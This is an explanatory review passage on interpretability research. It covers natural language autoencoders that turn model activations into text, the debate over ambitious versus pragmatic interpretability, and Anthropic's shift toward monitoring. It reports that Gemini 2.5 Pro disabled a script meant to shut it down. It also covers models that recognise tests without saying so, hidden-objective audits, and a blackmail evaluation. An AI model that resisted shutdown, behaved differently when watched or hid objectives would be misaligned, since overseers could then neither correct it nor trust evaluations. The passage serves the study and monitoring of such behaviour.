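An SAE turns an activation vector into a list of latents, and someone then has to work out what they mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. If x is the original vector, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, the loss is

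L = ‖x − R(z)‖²

As with an SAE, the researchers don't need labels for what the vector represents. Gradient descent can train the reconstructor directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It generates different descriptions, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

This loss doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after that stage and 60–80% by the end of training. To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the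 information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

During the development of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Their descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, as if it were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. A supervised probe would have been little help until someone had thought of that explanation.

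The researchers also used NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any sampled token referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

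These percentages are useful for comparisons, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in words, partly because the 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

Awareness also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from it, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. The steering results show that the NLA can detect a direction for awareness. The results from realistic prompts are weaker evidence, because the verbalizer is a capable language model. If the vector only recorded the details of an artificial scenario, the verbalizer might infer from them that the scenario was a test, and it would be less likely to do so when the prompt was more realistic. Fraser-Taliente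 and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the vector contains.

Many of the descriptions also contained false claims. One description of a text about Korean history named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims didn't fall during training, and researchers can't check claims about what the model was thinking the way they can check claims about the text.

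In a new version of the hidden-objective game, AI agents with an NLA could find the objective without access to training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help. This is an advance on the earlier results, with two qualifications. The NLA had started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on the invented documents, so some of its knowledge may have come from its own weights instead of the vectors. And agents that could search only the early training data, which contained those documents, found them almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit. It did help agents that could search all the training data, because they mostly looked in the later stages.

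NLAs also take a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens about each vector. This makes it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE or a linear probe can process far more text.

### The argument over aims

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott rejected the whole bottom-up project in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They compare a large model to the weather or a brain, whose behaviour emerges from so many interacting parts that no short list of mechanisms explains it. They argue that understanding a model completely would require compressing its vast number of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to follow, which seems very unlikely. They recommend starting with patterns across the whole network that affect its behaviour, and working down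 only as far as necessary.

The steering of Sonnet 4.5 fits this recommendation well, since it didn't require tracing a circuit. The argument is also strong against the hope of a complete explanation, but it is weaker against partial explanations, because researchers can show that a model identifies a state before naming its capital without explaining everything else in the model.

Google DeepMind's team reached a more moderate conclusion. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, citing their own probing results, other groups' failures, and problems such as absorption. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced a wider change of strategy. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and now thought they would have learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. They still recommended SAEs for discovery.

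Under the new strategy, researchers choose a task that stands in for a future safety problem and try the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

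Nanda and colleagues describe ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and want to judge it by the same practical tests. Defenders of the ambitious aim object to that standard. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that "for the most important breakthroughs, it's nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" in advance, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that if researchers must keep beating simple methods, "the work that survives is whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". Leo Gao of OpenAI also defended the ambitious aim in December 2025, pointing to steady progress towards smaller and more faithful circuits, including those in his team's sparse models. Cammarata's findings about neurons have since given its defenders another reason for optimism.

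The examples of Newton and Darwin show that a practical test can come too early, but they don't help anyone recognise which impractical research will eventually succeed. The limits of rival methods are a better argument for the ambitious programme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an NLA can't reveal the algorithm a model uses, and that a model may contain information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. To use a simple probe, someone has to know what to look for. If a future model concealed something nobody had thought of, a detailed account of its mechanisms might be the only way to find it.

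Anthropic, where much of the ambitious work took place, has moved in the same direction as DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had shifted from fully decomposing networks to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while the need for practical tools had grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. After real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on outside targets, investigators have also asked what a model was thinking when it acted.

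The team now concentrates on monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
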